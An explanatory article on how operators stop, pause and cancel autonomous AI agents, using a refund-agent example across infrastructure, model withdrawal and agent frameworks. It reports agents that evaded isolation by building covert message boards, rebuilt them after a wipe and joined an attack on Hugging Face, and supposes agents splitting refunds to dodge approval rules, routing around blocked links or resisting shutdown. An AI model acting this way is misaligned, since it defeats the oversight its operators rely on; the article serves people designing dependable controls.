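# Kill switches and halting mechanisms for autonomous AI agents

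## What does stopping an AI agent involve?

A kill switch for an AI agent is any mechanism that lets someone other than the agent end its activity quickly. An agent is an AI model that runs in a loop inside software called a harness. The harness gives the model information, carries out the actions it requests on other systems, such as searching a database or paying an invoice, and keeps records. Developers often build harnesses with libraries or platforms called agent frameworks, such as LangGraph or the OpenAI Agents SDK.

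An AI agent acts through accounts and services outside its own program, which often belong to other companies. Much of the activity it started may therefore continue after the program ends. How much continues depends on which part someone stops and when.

Suppose a shop has sold a batch of faulty kettles at €40 each and has assigned a customer-support agent to refund the buyers. The agent can look up orders, issue refunds and send email. It has also started two sub-agents, one to search older orders for more buyers and one to write to customers whose refunds have gone through. When the agent is halfway down the list, an employee notices that people who bought one kettle are receiving €80 and wants to stop the agent.

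### One cycle of the loop

The harness begins a cycle by sending the model a request that contains its instructions, the history so far and a list of the available tools. The model's reply contains a tool call, which is a request for the harness to carry out an action, such as refunding €80 on an order. Before any money moves, the harness checks whether its rules allow the call. It may also hold the call at an approval gate, where the run waits for a person to approve or reject it. If the call is allowed, the harness starts the refund tool, which sends the refund request to the shop's payment processor along with a credential, the digital key that proves the shop's authority. The processor replies that it has accepted the refund. The harness records this reply and includes it in the next request to the model, whose answer may contain another tool call.

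The cycle repeats until the model replies without a tool call or the harness reaches a limit. In the desktop harness that Joshi built and describes in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), the limit is about 100 cycles. A run is one execution of the agent on one task, from start to finish or stop.

Joshi treats the model as untrusted and its reply as a request with no authority of its own. The legal scholar Oren Perez bases an argument about stopping on the same fact in *The Law of Stop* (2026). Perez points out that a model told to send an email only outputs a request, and the program that holds the mail account sends the email. Even a reply in which the model resists its own shutdown has no effect until a program executes it. That program is conventional software, so revoking its credential, closing its account or cutting its connection will stop it, whatever text the model produces.

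### Why ending the program does not recall the refund

Perez's argument applies to what the program has not yet done. It does not help with side effects, which are changes that a tool call makes outside the agent, once they have passed their commit point. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) defines the commit point as the moment after which the tool can no longer reverse the effect on its own, such as when an email is handed off for delivery or a request captures a payment.

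For the kettle refund, the commit point comes when the processor accepts the request. If the employee kills the harness before the refund tool has sent anything, the customer receives nothing. Once the processor has accepted the request, the customer receives €80 even if the employee kills the harness, because the processor has all the information it needs and runs on its own servers. If the employee kills the harness while the request is in transit, nobody at the shop can tell whether the refund will go through. The harness may also stop after the processor accepts the refund but before the reply reaches the shop's records, which then show no refund even though the customer will get one.

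To recover the €40, the shop has to take a new action, such as charging the customer's card or writing to ask for the money back. Each of these needs its own permission and can also fail.

Something similar can happen on a single computer. Joshi pressed Ctrl-C, the usual keyboard command for interrupting a program, while the harness was running a 30-second command. The harness immediately reported that the command had aborted before completion, but in all three trials the command kept running and finished its side effect. When Joshi instead killed the engine (the part of the harness that runs the loop), the command stopped too, also in all three trials. Joshi built the harness and ran only a few trials on it, but they show that a harness can report a stop that has not happened.

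### The parts that a stop can reach

Someone who wants to stop the kettle agent has at least seven places to act, and each leaves something else running.

| Where the stop acts | What ends | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Model inference (the computation that produces replies) | New tool calls | A tool call already under way |
| Harness process | The loop and its record-keeping | Accepted refunds; sub-agents that run as separate processes |
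| Refund tool | New refunds through that tool | Order searches, and emails about refunds |
| Processor credential | New requests made with that credential, by any program or person | The loop; refunds the processor has accepted |
| Network connection | Traffic in both directions | Local work; remote work whose confirmations can no longer arrive |
| One sub-agent | That sub-agent's loop | The main agent and the other sub-agent |
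| Work handed to another system | The queued item, if its new holder can still cancel it | The agent, which may submit the same item again |

The scope of a stop is what it applies to, which may be one action, one run, one agent, one customer account or a whole model. Scope is hard to get right once agents share their results. According to *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026), stopping only the faulty agent misses the agents that have already read its output, while stopping the whole team destroys sound work. In the kettle case, the sub-agent that writes to customers may already have a list of €80 refunds. If the employee stops only the main agent, that sub-agent keeps sending emails confirming the wrong amount. Stopping all three agents also ends the search for further buyers, which was working correctly.

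### Kinds of stop

A pause keeps the run's state so that the run can continue later. The state includes the history, the results of earlier tool calls and the place reached in the list of buyers. A saved copy of the state from which the run can resume is called a checkpoint. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) formally defines a pause as an operation that takes the current execution state σ, a condition φ and an optional time limit τ. The operation suspends the agent and issues a token for resuming. Execution continues from σ when φ becomes true or τ runs out.

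For the kettle agent, φ might be that a person has corrected the refund amount. If the employee pauses the run with a time limit of one hour and the correction takes two, the €80 refunds start again after the first hour under this definition. A pause used as a safety measure should probably have no time limit, or the run should be cancelled when the limit expires.

Cancellation ends a run for good while the surrounding software keeps running. After the kettle run is cancelled, the shop's support system goes on serving other customers. According to Joshi, once a harness has accepted a cancellation, it must not start any tool or send the model a new request. It must also withdraw any open approval request, stop the sub-agents, and later give the model only a true account of what happened. If an approval request such as "Allow this refund?" stays on a colleague's screen, a late click can issue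 the refund after the stop.

A restriction reduces what a running agent may do, or how fast, without ending the run. The shop could cap each refund at €40, allow one refund a minute, or withdraw the refund tool but leave the order search. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes a "containment ladder" from IBM's AGENTSAFE framework. The ladder starts with restrictions, first limiting the rate of tool calls and then isolating sensitive resources, and reserves a kill switch with no recovery for critical cases.

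The industry uses "kill switch" more loosely than the definition given at the start, but more strictly in one respect. Stephen Bigelow of TechTarget, a technology industry publisher, includes temporary pauses and automatic circuit breakers, which halt an agent when it crosses a limit, such as one on spending. But Bigelow also says a kill switch must sit outside the harness, which would exclude the Stop button in most agent software. In one of Bigelow's examples, a support agent issues refunds outside company policy. Bigelow suggests disabling the agent, revoking its access to tools and halting its current sessions.

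Stops differ in whether they depend on the agent's compliance. A cooperative halt works only if the agent or its code obeys the request. The simplest example is a message telling the agent to stop, and *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) tests whether models obey one that arrives partway through a task. An enforced halt comes from software or hardware outside the agent and takes effect whatever the agent does, as when the operating system kills the harness process or the payment processor rejects a revoked credential. A Stop button inside the harness is a cooperative halt because, although the model cannot refuse it, it works only if the harness's own code checks for the request at the right moments. Joshi notes that a harness that checks once per cycle can let a tool start after a stop request, and that checking before every tool start and every model request prevents this.

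Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* argues that a stop must be enforced, because an instruction to stop is of little use if the agent can still use its tools. The article recommends a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells its agents to stop and then checks that they have lost access to its systems and are doing nothing. It also recommends that the drill cover agents working as a team.

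Enforcement requires what computer scientists call complete mediation, which means that every side effect must pass through one point that can refuse it. If the kettle agent can also open the processor's website in a browser, disabling the refund tool still leaves it another way to access the money.

### The emergency stop and where the comparison fails

The kill switch comes from machinery, where it aborts an operation as fast as possible. Designers make it simple enough for a panicked operator or a bystander to use, and they accept damage to the machine to protect people. An ordinary shutdown stops the work in an orderly way and leaves the machine intact.

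The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 20, 2027, distinguishes three kinds of stop. A normal stop brings the machine safely to a complete halt, after which the energy supply to the parts that drive it must be shut off. An operational stop leaves that supply on, so the machine must be monitored to make sure it stays still. An emergency stop must halt the hazardous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. Cancelling an AI agent resembles a normal stop, while pausing one is closer to an operational stop, since the agent still has its credentials and something has to prevent it from acting.

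Some of the regulation's rules for emergency stops suit agents well. Releasing the button must not restart the machine, only allow someone to restart it. A pause that expires on a timer would break this rule. The emergency stop must also back up other safeguards, not replace them. In the shop's case, one such safeguard, a rule that no refund may exceed the purchase price, would have prevented the episode.

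Stopping a machine too quickly can be dangerous. Perez contrasts an escalator's "glide stop", which slows the steps gently, with its emergency stop, which can injure riders. A chemical plant is a harder case. An abrupt halt can cause the toxic gas release that operators want to prevent, so they have to shut the plant down in a fixed sequence. The kettle agent has a mild version of this problem. If the employee stops it after it issues a refund but before it sends the matching email, the customer gets money with no explanation.

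Unlike a factory press, which is one object in one place, an agent is software, and a new run can start from the same instructions after the old one has ended. Zhan and colleagues describe a case from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities and agents that were supposed to work in isolation turned a shared package repository into a message board. OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the repository, but within two days newly started agents had built another board. Roughly 1,200 agents used it, and about 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

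The comparison with a machine also fails for remote effects. Cutting the power to a press removes the force that moves it, but cutting the power to an agent leaves the payment processor running on its own supply. An agent's credentials are its closest equivalent to an energy supply, but the resemblance is only partial, because a machine can hold stored energy after the supply is off, and the regulation requires a safe way to discharge it. The agent's equivalent of stored energy is the work it has left with others. Perez mentions tasks already scheduled and instructions already sent, each of which a clean stop has to close in turn.

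For machines that work together, the regulation requires stop controls that can also halt related equipment if its continued operation may be dangerous. This is feasible when the machines were made to work as one assembly, but the shop has no such control over its payment processor or email provider. In Perez's account, the developer, the deployer and the infrastructure operator can each stop only part of an agentic system.

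Orderly shutdown also lacks a settled procedure. Casper and colleagues write that retiring an agent involves deleting or exporting data, revoking credentials, ending sub-agents and background tasks, releasing cloud and network resources, and preserving evidence for audit. They leave how to do this safely to future work.

### What makes a stop a good one

Besides halting the agent, a good stop should preserve state, so that the shop knows which buyers have received refunds and can resume without paying them again. It should affect only its intended targets, in this case the refunds and the emails that depend on them, and not the search for further buyers or the support system's other customers. It should also work across different software, because the shop may have built its main agent with one framework and bought a sub-agent that runs on another.

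These properties conflict with one another. Killing a process works on almost any program, but it destroys any state the harness has not saved and ends everything else in that process. An agent framework's pause function keeps the state but works only on runs the framework controls. Revoking the processor credential blocks new refunds from every agent that uses it, whatever its framework, and does not affect the shop's records. It also prevents staff from issuing refunds by hand, unless the shop has given the agent its own credential.

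## What happens when the infrastructure under an agent is switched off?

An operator with no finer control over an agent can often switch off something it runs on. From smallest to largest, the options are the harness process, the container or virtual machine around it, the network connection, the model and the hardware. Suppose the shop runs its refund agent on a server rented from a cloud company, while a model provider computes the replies on its own machines.

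### Ending the process

On Linux, the operating system of most servers, an operator ends a process by sending it a signal. One such signal, SIGTERM, is a cooperative halt because a program can catch it and carry on. DevOpsCube's *Kubernetes Graceful Shutdown with SIGTERM & preStop Hooks* describes how programs usually handle it: they accept no new requests, finish the ones in progress, close their database connections and exit. While finishing a request, the refund agent could pay out another €80 after the employee has asked for the stop.

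No program can catch, block or ignore SIGKILL, the forced signal, according to Debian's copy of the Linux manual. It ends the harness at once, and any reply from the payment processor that the harness had not yet saved is lost. Sub-agents in separate processes keep running because the signal reaches only the process that the employee specifies. Other users of the server are unaffected unless the same process was also serving them.

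SIGSTOP has the same status in the manual. It freezes a process and leaves its memory intact until another signal, SIGCONT, resumes it, so it works as a crude pause on any harness. But nothing outside the process freezes with it. While the agent is frozen, the payment processor may accept a refund that was in transit, and the connection that should return the confirmation may time out. When the agent resumes, its refund tool treats the request as failed and may send the refund again.

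### Stopping the container or virtual machine

A container is a sealed-off group of processes that shares a server's operating system with other containers. If the main agent and its two sub-agents run in one container, stopping it ends all three. Many companies manage containers with Kubernetes, which groups them into units called pods. When someone deletes a pod, Kubernetes sends SIGTERM to its containers and waits 30 seconds by default, according to Google Cloud's *Kubernetes best practices*. It then sends SIGKILL to every process still running in the pod, as Kubernetes' *Termination of Pods* explains.

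The 30 seconds between SIGTERM and the forced kill give a web server time to finish sending pages, but they suit a misbehaving agent less well. If the harness ignores SIGTERM and issues a refund every five seconds, about six more customers receive €80 before the forced kill. Google Cloud advises operators to lengthen the wait for programs that are slow to shut down. A shop whose agent handles money may prefer to shorten it, although the harness may then have no time to record its last refund.

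A virtual machine imitates a whole computer in software and runs its own operating system. Powering it off immediately ends every container inside it and erases its memory, but files on its disk survive. If the shop's website runs on the same virtual machine, it goes offline too. Most virtual machine software can instead suspend the machine and save its memory to disk, which keeps the agent's state, but connections expire as they do with SIGSTOP.

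### Why a killed agent can come back

Server software generally treats a dead process as a fault to repair. Suppose the employee kills the harness at two o'clock.

When the container fails, Kubernetes applies the restart policy, which can be "Always", "OnFailure" or "Never". Under the first two, it restarts the harness. If a program keeps failing, Kubernetes waits longer before each new attempt, and it returns to short waits once the program has run well for ten minutes, according to kubernetes-docs.pages.dev's *Pod Lifecycle*. This slows down a program that crashes whenever it starts, but hardly delays an agent that was running normally until someone killed it. Deleting the pod may not help either, because Kubernetes creates a replacement if the shop has configured it to keep one copy of the agent running.

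A queue can also restart the refund job. Many companies put jobs in a queue for worker programs to collect, and the queue keeps each job until a worker reports that it has finished, so that a crash doesn't lose the work. A killed worker never sends that report, so after a set time the queue gives the job to another worker. The new worker starts with the first buyer on the list unless the shop's records show who has already received money.

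A schedule restarts the agent even when there is no fault to repair. If the shop starts a refund run every hour, killing the two o'clock run does not stop the three o'clock run. Cosmic, a company that sells content-management software with built-in agents, advertises this as a strength. Spiro (2026) explains in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* that when a scheduled Cosmic agent loses its model, the run logs a failure and skips that cycle, and the next cycle stays scheduled.

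Requests that the agent sent before it stopped can still take effect, even if it never restarts. Gulf News warns that a quiet dashboard can make a problem seem over while connected services are still processing earlier instructions. In the shop's case, those instructions would be refunds at the payment processor and emails waiting at the email provider.

The employee should therefore switch off the schedule, hold the queue and set the number of copies to zero before killing the harness. If the employee kills the harness first, a new agent may start before they can switch off the schedule. After the kill, the employee should check with the processor which refunds it has accepted.

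### Cutting the network

Blocking the server's network connection stops new refunds, emails and requests to the model, including those of any sub-agent on the same server. The processes keep running with their memory intact, so less is lost than if they were killed. However, the harness may keep retrying its blocked requests and succeed as soon as someone restores the connection. Everything else on that connection also goes offline, possibly including the employee's own remote access to the server.

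The employee could instead cut only one link, and the effect depends on which one. Cutting the link to the model prevents new tool calls but lets the current one finish. If the employee cuts the link to the payment processor, refunds are blocked, but the model still receives error messages and may try another route, such as the processor's website. Gulf News reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre wants emergency controls to be able to cut both network access and the link to the model. Cutting both is clearly safer for the refund agent, because a model that receives no error messages cannot look for ways around them.

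### Stopping the model at its provider

A model provider can block one customer or withdraw a model from everyone. Either way, the harness keeps running and retains its records, but it gets an error instead of the model's next reply. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models from all customers, which affected the products built on them.

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected cybersecurity partners. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, it received a US export control order to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including its own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that the government had issued the order after learning of a way to bypass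 Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic disagreed that this justified a recall, but complied.

The order did not cover American users, but they also lost access. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. In any stop, whoever carries it out can spare some users only if they can distinguish them from the rest.

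The withdrawal took up to several hours. IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) reproduces a notice from Anthropic's status page, timestamped 12:50 a.m. on June 13. If that is Coordinated Universal Time, as seems likely, Anthropic posted the notice about three and a half hours after the order arrived. By 9:59 p.m. Eastern, according to AI Central's *Grounded*, requests to either model returned an error that directed users to the older Claude Opus 4.8. In Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence*, Ashish Tandon, who runs the Indian security company Indusface, put the time at under ninety minutes. He may be right about some customers, because the notice shows when Anthropic announced the suspension, not when each customer lost access.

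Anthropic also needed other companies to act. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells access to Claude models. Anthropic asked it to revoke access to both models for all users in all regions, according to a notice in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot, its family of coding assistants, including a cloud agent. Copilot's other Claude models remained available.

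The effect on agents built on Fable 5 depended on whether their software had a substitute ready. Tandon described Indian teams that lost access overnight, with no warning or recourse. Spiro, writing for Cosmic, reports that the company disabled Fable 5 and automatically switched every agent that used it to Opus 4.8, with no downtime and no action by customers. After Fable 5 returned, those agents stayed on Opus 4.8 unless a customer switched them back.

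The withdrawal stopped the model but not Cosmic's agents. That was harmless here because the government objected to the model. The same outcome would be bad for the kettle shop. If the €80 refunds come from a mistake in the agent's instructions or in the order data, a substitute model will probably make the same mistake, and the harness will keep issuing them.

Following business continuity advice makes an agent more likely to keep running after its model is deliberately switched off. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that workflows could fail overnight if a model becomes unavailable, and recommends finding alternative models in advance. This is sensible protection against an outage, but a harness that cannot distinguish an outage from a deliberate stop will switch models in both cases. A company with a substitute model therefore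 also needs a way to turn off the substitution.

Access came back in stages. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some "trusted" US organisations on June 26. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 and Mythos 5 returned on July 1, but customers who used Fable 5 through AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft had to wait for Anthropic to re-enable it there.

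Fable 5 also returned with a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the reported bypass in more than 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. A coding agent that resumed work after 19 days could therefore have some of its requests sent to a different model.

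A provider can withdraw only what it or its partners run. Tandon notes that nobody can revoke an open-weight model (one whose files can be downloaded) from a company that runs it on its own machines.

### Switching off hardware

Cutting the power to a server erases its memory and ends every process on it, including other customers' programs if the cloud company has placed them on the same machine. The agent can still return, because Kubernetes handles the dead server like any other fault and starts a new copy on a different server if the shop has configured it to keep one running. Switching off the model provider's hardware would interrupt every customer whose requests those machines were handling, and the shop's harness would register only another failed request.

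NVIDIA's Sentry is security software that cuts off much less than switching off the infrastructure would. IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* dates it to September 28, 2026. Sentry runs on a BlueField-4, a separate processor for network traffic, while the agents run on the server's main processors. In the design NVIDIA (2026) describes, the BlueField-4 sits on the server's only path to the model, and a gateway on it decrypts the agent's traffic and checks each request against the operator's rules. Another component checks the memory in which the agent runs for signs of tampering, and AI classifiers look for unusual behaviour. If Sentry finds a violation, it can block the request or cut the agent's communications.

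The main advantage of this separation is that an agent that breaks out of its software restrictions and takes over the server still has no control over the BlueField-4. NVIDIA says an agent can be contained in milliseconds, but speed helps only once something has identified the behaviour as wrong. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* notes that the operator's policies determine what counts as a violation, and that it remains open whether the system will reliably recognise harmful behaviour. The kettle agent has permission to issue refunds, so an €80 refund doesn't violate any access restriction. Sentry would catch it only if the shop had written a suitable rule about amounts or a classifier found the payments unusual.

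Sentry also protects only servers that have the necessary processor. Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware 'kill switch' to stop AI agents that go rogue* calls Sentry a safety net, not a universal off switch for AI.

A 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, comes closer to a universal switch. It would require AI chips to have a valid operating licence to run. A chip without one would stop working, and any AI system that depended on it would lose its computing power. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* summarises the two main difficulties. Versions of the technology exist but would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to get around them, and the countries with access to advanced chips would have to agree to build the mechanism into every one of those chips. Axios still described the scheme as a proposal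 after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

Even if it worked, a licence would be a very blunt way to stop one agent, because it acts on a chip that may be serving many customers at once. The agent's harness usually runs on an ordinary processor that needs no such licence, so it would keep running and could switch to a model on other chips, as Cosmic's agents switched to Opus 4.8.

### Is there a plug to pull?

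A company can turn off individual servers, but powerful AI systems run across many computers, so Axios concludes that there is no single point at which to cut the power. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI in general runs on phones, laptops and data centre networks, and that anyone who wanted to shut it down would first have to find all of it. Jason Rebholz, co-founder of the security company Evoke Security, told IT Brew that a universal kill switch is close to impossible today and compared it to shutting down the internet worldwide.

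Rebholz proposes a more modest goal, in which an organisation controls its own agents and uses ordinary cyber defences to keep other people's agents out. The kettle shop needs to stop only its three agents, not every copy of a model, and it can do so if it knows which servers, queues, schedules and accounts they use. Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert recommends keeping such an inventory and giving each agent its own identity, so that the shop can withdraw one agent's access through its cloud platform.

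Rebholz and Wilson are answering different questions, and both seem right. A shop can stop agents on its own infrastructure without being able to stop AI everywhere. An agent is harder to stop if it leaves its operator's infrastructure, as OpenAI's agents did when they reached Hugging Face's systems. While its model still runs on the operator's machines, the operator can prevent new tool calls by stopping the model, but programs the agent has already started on other people's computers would continue. If the agent could run a copy of an open-weight model on one of those computers, it would no longer need the operator's machines.

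A survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, published in July 2026 and reported by ITPro, found that 79% of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks had forecast 60%. Some of these organisations may have a shutdown method that would work, but restarts and leftover jobs are easy to miss until someone tests it.

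## How do agent frameworks pause and resume a run?

Most stops that act on infrastructure lose the kettle agent's place in the list of buyers, but agent frameworks offer pauses that keep it. Their developers designed these pauses mainly for approvals, where the shop decides in advance which refunds need a person's consent and the run waits at those points. Fewer frameworks provide the unplanned pause that an employee needs after noticing €80 refunds halfway down the list.

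### How one pause works

In LangGraph, a framework from LangChain, a developer builds the harness as a graph. Each node is a piece of code with one job, such as calling the model or issuing a refund, and the connections between nodes determine what runs next. Suppose the shop wants to approve every refund above €40.

When the refund node receives a request for €80, it calls the "interrupt" function with the order number and the amount. According to LangChain, the function raises an exception, the signal that programs normally use for errors, which stops the node and causes LangGraph to pause. LangGraph saves a checkpoint and passes the order details to the caller, the program that started the run. The caller can show them to a colleague on a web page. The run waits until the colleague responds and cannot restart on a timer.

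Once the colleague decides, the caller starts the graph again with the decision and a thread ID, which LangGraph uses to find the right checkpoint. The refund node runs again, and this time the interrupt function returns the decision instead of pausing. The node issues or skips the refund, and the graph moves on. If the caller supplies a new thread ID by mistake, LangGraph starts from an empty state.

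When a run resumes, LangGraph restarts the interrupted node from its first line, not from the interrupt. A node that made a payment before pausing for approval would repeat the payment, so LangChain advises developers to put side effects after the interrupt or in a separate node.

Two other coding mistakes can defeat the gate. Developers often wrap risky code in a handler that catches every exception, including the pause signal, so the run does not pause. The other mistake is letting a node ask for several approvals in an order that can change. LangGraph matches answers to questions by position, so if the node goes through the buyers in a different order after resuming, it may apply the approval for one refund to another.

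LangGraph can check the form of a decision, for example that it contains a yes or a no, but this does not establish who made it. Khan leaves that to whoever deploys the agent, so the shop's software has to check that the person who clicked "approve" had the authority to.

### Where each framework puts the pause

LangGraph runs a graph in rounds, called supersteps. All the nodes due in a round run in parallel, and the next round starts when they have finished. Several nodes in one round can each request approval, and the caller then returns a set of answers labelled with the question IDs. LangChain says an interrupt pauses the graph's execution, but Khan found that a side effect elsewhere in the same round can still occur.

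In LlamaIndex Workflows, each step runs when an event of the right type arrives and emits another event when it finishes. LlamaIndex's *Human in the Loop* recommends splitting an approval into two steps. The first emits an event that asks for input, and the second runs only when an event with the answer arrives. Because a separate step handles the answer, the code before the question doesn't have to run again. A single step can also wait for an answer partway through its code, but when it resumes, it reruns the code before the wait, as a LangGraph node does.

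The caller may have to wait days for the answer. LlamaIndex suggests saving the workflow's context (its record of the run so far) to a database and then cancelling the original run. When the answer arrives, the caller creates a new run from the saved context and sends it the answer. If the original run weren't cancelled, it would stay in memory, waiting for an answer that goes to the new run.

Microsoft released its Agent Framework for general use in April 2026 as the successor to AutoGen and Semantic Kernel. Components called executors pass messages to one another, and one executor can send to several at once. Mintlify's *Human in the loop* describes a cycle in which an executor requests information, the workflow pauses and emits an event, and an outside system collects the response. The workflow then resumes and passes the response to a handler the developer wrote for that executor.

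In the OpenAI Agents SDK, the developer attaches the approval rule to a tool. The rule can require approval for every call or only for calls with certain arguments, so the shop could hold any refund above €40. According to OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, the SDK checks this rule whenever the model requests the tool. If the call needs approval and nobody has decided yet, the run pauses and the caller receives the agent's name, the tool's name and the arguments. The caller saves the run's state, records an approval or a rejection, and resumes the run from that state.

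One reply from the model can contain several tool calls. If a reviewer approves some and leaves the rest undecided, the SDK carries out the approved ones and pauses again for the others. Approval requests from sub-agents within the main agent's run appear in the same list, so one person can review them all.

A colleague can approve a tool for the rest of the run. The SDK stores that choice in the saved state, so it persists through a pause and a reload, and no later refund in that run will wait for approval. A rejection stops only one call, and the run continues. The SDK gives the model a message about the rejection, and the model can try something else. For example, the kettle agent could respond to a rejected €80 refund by requesting two €40 refunds, neither of which the shop's rule would hold for approval.

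CrewAI organises agents into a crew with roles and tasks. Khan reports that its human-input function asks a person for feedback after a tool has run. This suits a draft report, which the agent can revise, but a reviewer would see the €80 refund only after the agent had sent the money.

### Pausing at a moment nobody planned

An approval gate does not help the employee if the shop never wrote a rule about refunds above €40. LangChain's *Fault tolerance* describes the drain, a LangGraph function added in version 1.2 that stops a run from outside. The developer attaches a control object to the run when it starts, and any part of the program can later use that object to request a drain. LangGraph then finishes the current round, saves a checkpoint and ends the run with a notice that it was drained. The caller can resume the run later with the same thread ID.

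LangChain suggests triggering a drain when the harness receives SIGTERM, so that the harness can save its progress before it is forcibly killed. A drain lets the current node finish, so the delay depends on how much work the developer has put into that node. If a refund node pays every buyer in a single loop, the drain takes effect only after the last refund. LangGraph lets a node check whether anyone has requested a drain, and a careful developer would add that check before each refund.

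The OpenAI Agents SDK offers a similar choice for streamed runs, in which the caller receives output as the model produces it. The cancel function stops the run immediately by default, but it can instead let the current turn (one model reply and its tool calls) finish first. According to OpenAI's *Running agents*, the caller can later continue an interrupted turn from its saved state, so the cancel function can also serve as a pause.

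LlamaIndex has no single function for pausing and resuming a run, but a developer can combine existing features to do it. LlamaIndex's *Durable workflows* describes how a program can save the context during a run. The program can then cancel that run and start a new one from the saved context. The new run has to repeat any work the old one did after the save. If that work included a refund, the developer would need a safeguard against paying it twice.

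All these functions act on an object inside the program that started the run, so the employee cannot use them unless the developer has connected that object to a button or a command. Agno, another agent framework, also accepts cancellation requests through a web interface, which the shop could connect to its support dashboard. Like a drain, cancellation in Agno is slow because the framework marks the run and waits for the current step to finish before stopping it.

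### Why some code can be interrupted and some cannot

Cancellation within a program is usually cooperative. How well it works depends on how the developer wrote the tool.

Most Python frameworks run their tools as asynchronous tasks. A scheduler called the event loop runs many tasks on one thread, a single line of execution within a process. It can switch tasks only where the code uses "await", typically while a task waits for something outside the program. The refund tool might prepare its request, send it and await the payment processor's reply. While it waits, the event loop runs the sub-agent that searches old orders.

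The event loop cancels a task by raising an exception at the await where the task is waiting. The refund tool then stops waiting and can close its connection or write a record. Code between two awaits finishes first because the event loop cannot interrupt it. The halt is cooperative, since the task can also catch the exception and continue.

Some tools instead use blocking calls, which do not return until their work is finished. Many older database and payment libraries work this way. A blocking call on the event loop's thread would freeze every other task, so frameworks usually move it to a worker thread. The event loop can stop waiting for that thread, but Python has no safe way to end it from outside. The thread shares memory with the rest of the program, and killing it halfway through a change could leave data corrupted or locked. The harness can therefore report that it has cancelled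 the refund while the worker thread goes on to issue it. Killing the whole process does stop the thread.

How easily a tool can be stopped also depends on the programming language. Khan points out that JavaScript cannot interrupt a promise, the object that represents a pending result, so even asynchronous code keeps running unless it checks for cancellation itself. The same tool could therefore become harder to stop if a team moved its agent from the Python version of LangGraph to the JavaScript version.

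Time limits have the same weakness, because a framework enforces them by cancelling the task that has run too long. LangGraph rejects a graph that puts a time limit on a node with synchronous code, and the OpenAI Agents SDK rejects a time limit on a synchronous tool. These errors warn the developer, but LangChain suggests satisfying LangGraph's check by calling the blocking code on a worker thread from inside an asynchronous node. The time limit can then end the node's wait, but it can't stop the thread.

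### What time limits catch

LangGraph has two kinds of time limit for a node. A run timeout caps the total time of one attempt. An idle timeout restarts whenever the node shows progress, such as a new word from the model or a new tool call. The idle timeout catches an agent that has hung, but the kettle agent could keep issuing wrong refunds without triggering it, because each refund counts as progress.

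A time limit may not end the work either. LangGraph treats a timeout as a retryable error, so if the developer has also set a retry policy, the node starts again with a new time limit. This is useful when a website is slow, but retrying a refund node could refund the customer twice. The shop should probably turn retries off for that node or give each refund an ID that lets the processor recognise a repeat.

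LlamaIndex can put a time limit on a whole workflow, and it emits a different event depending on whether a run timed out, was cancelled or failed. This helps the employee, who needs to know whether the agent stopped because of a request or for some other reason. Khan found no built-in time limit for a whole run in LangGraph or Microsoft Agent Framework, so developers who want one have to add it in the surrounding program.

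| Framework | What triggers a pause | What the checkpoint contains | Where the run resumes | Cancellation and time limits | Can an operator pause it at any moment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | An interrupt in the developer's code | The graph's state | At the start of the node that asked | Drain between rounds; time limits on asynchronous nodes | They can ask at any moment; it takes effect after the current round |
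| LlamaIndex Workflows | A step that emits a request for input | The workflow's context, including finished steps | At the step that receives the answer | Cancel function; time limit on the workflow | Yes, if the developer's program saves the context and then cancels |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | An executor's request for information | Results of completed work | At the handler for the response | Asynchronous tools can be cancelled; no built-in limit on a run | Only where the developer placed a request |
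| OpenAI Agents SDK | A tool call that needs approval | The application's data, approvals, tool inputs, usage and unfinished sub-agent runs | At the tool call that was waiting | Cancel at once or after the turn; time limits on asynchronous tools | Yes for streamed runs, at once or after the current turn |
| CrewAI | A review after a tool has run | No pending action, because the tool has already run | After the review | Time and iteration limits | Only at the review |

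OpenAI warns developers not to keep secrets in the application data that the SDK saves, because they become part of the checkpoint. It also recommends storing a version number with any run that may wait a long time, since a new release of the agent may not be able to load the old state.

### How a run ends without anyone stopping it

Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, examined 17 agent frameworks and found that 13 rely on a signal from the model to determine when the work is done. The OpenAI Agents SDK ends a run when the model gives an answer of the expected type with no tool calls. CAMEL checks the text for the phrase "CAMEL_TASK_DONE", and Hugging Face's smolagents has a special tool that the model uses to submit its final answer. In three frameworks, ordinary code determines when the work is done. LlamaIndex Workflows, for example, stops when a step returns a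 stop event. CrewAI documents a maximum number of iterations but no rule for normal completion, so Wang and colleagues left it unclassified. They chose the frameworks for variety, so 13 of 17 is not an estimate for the whole market.

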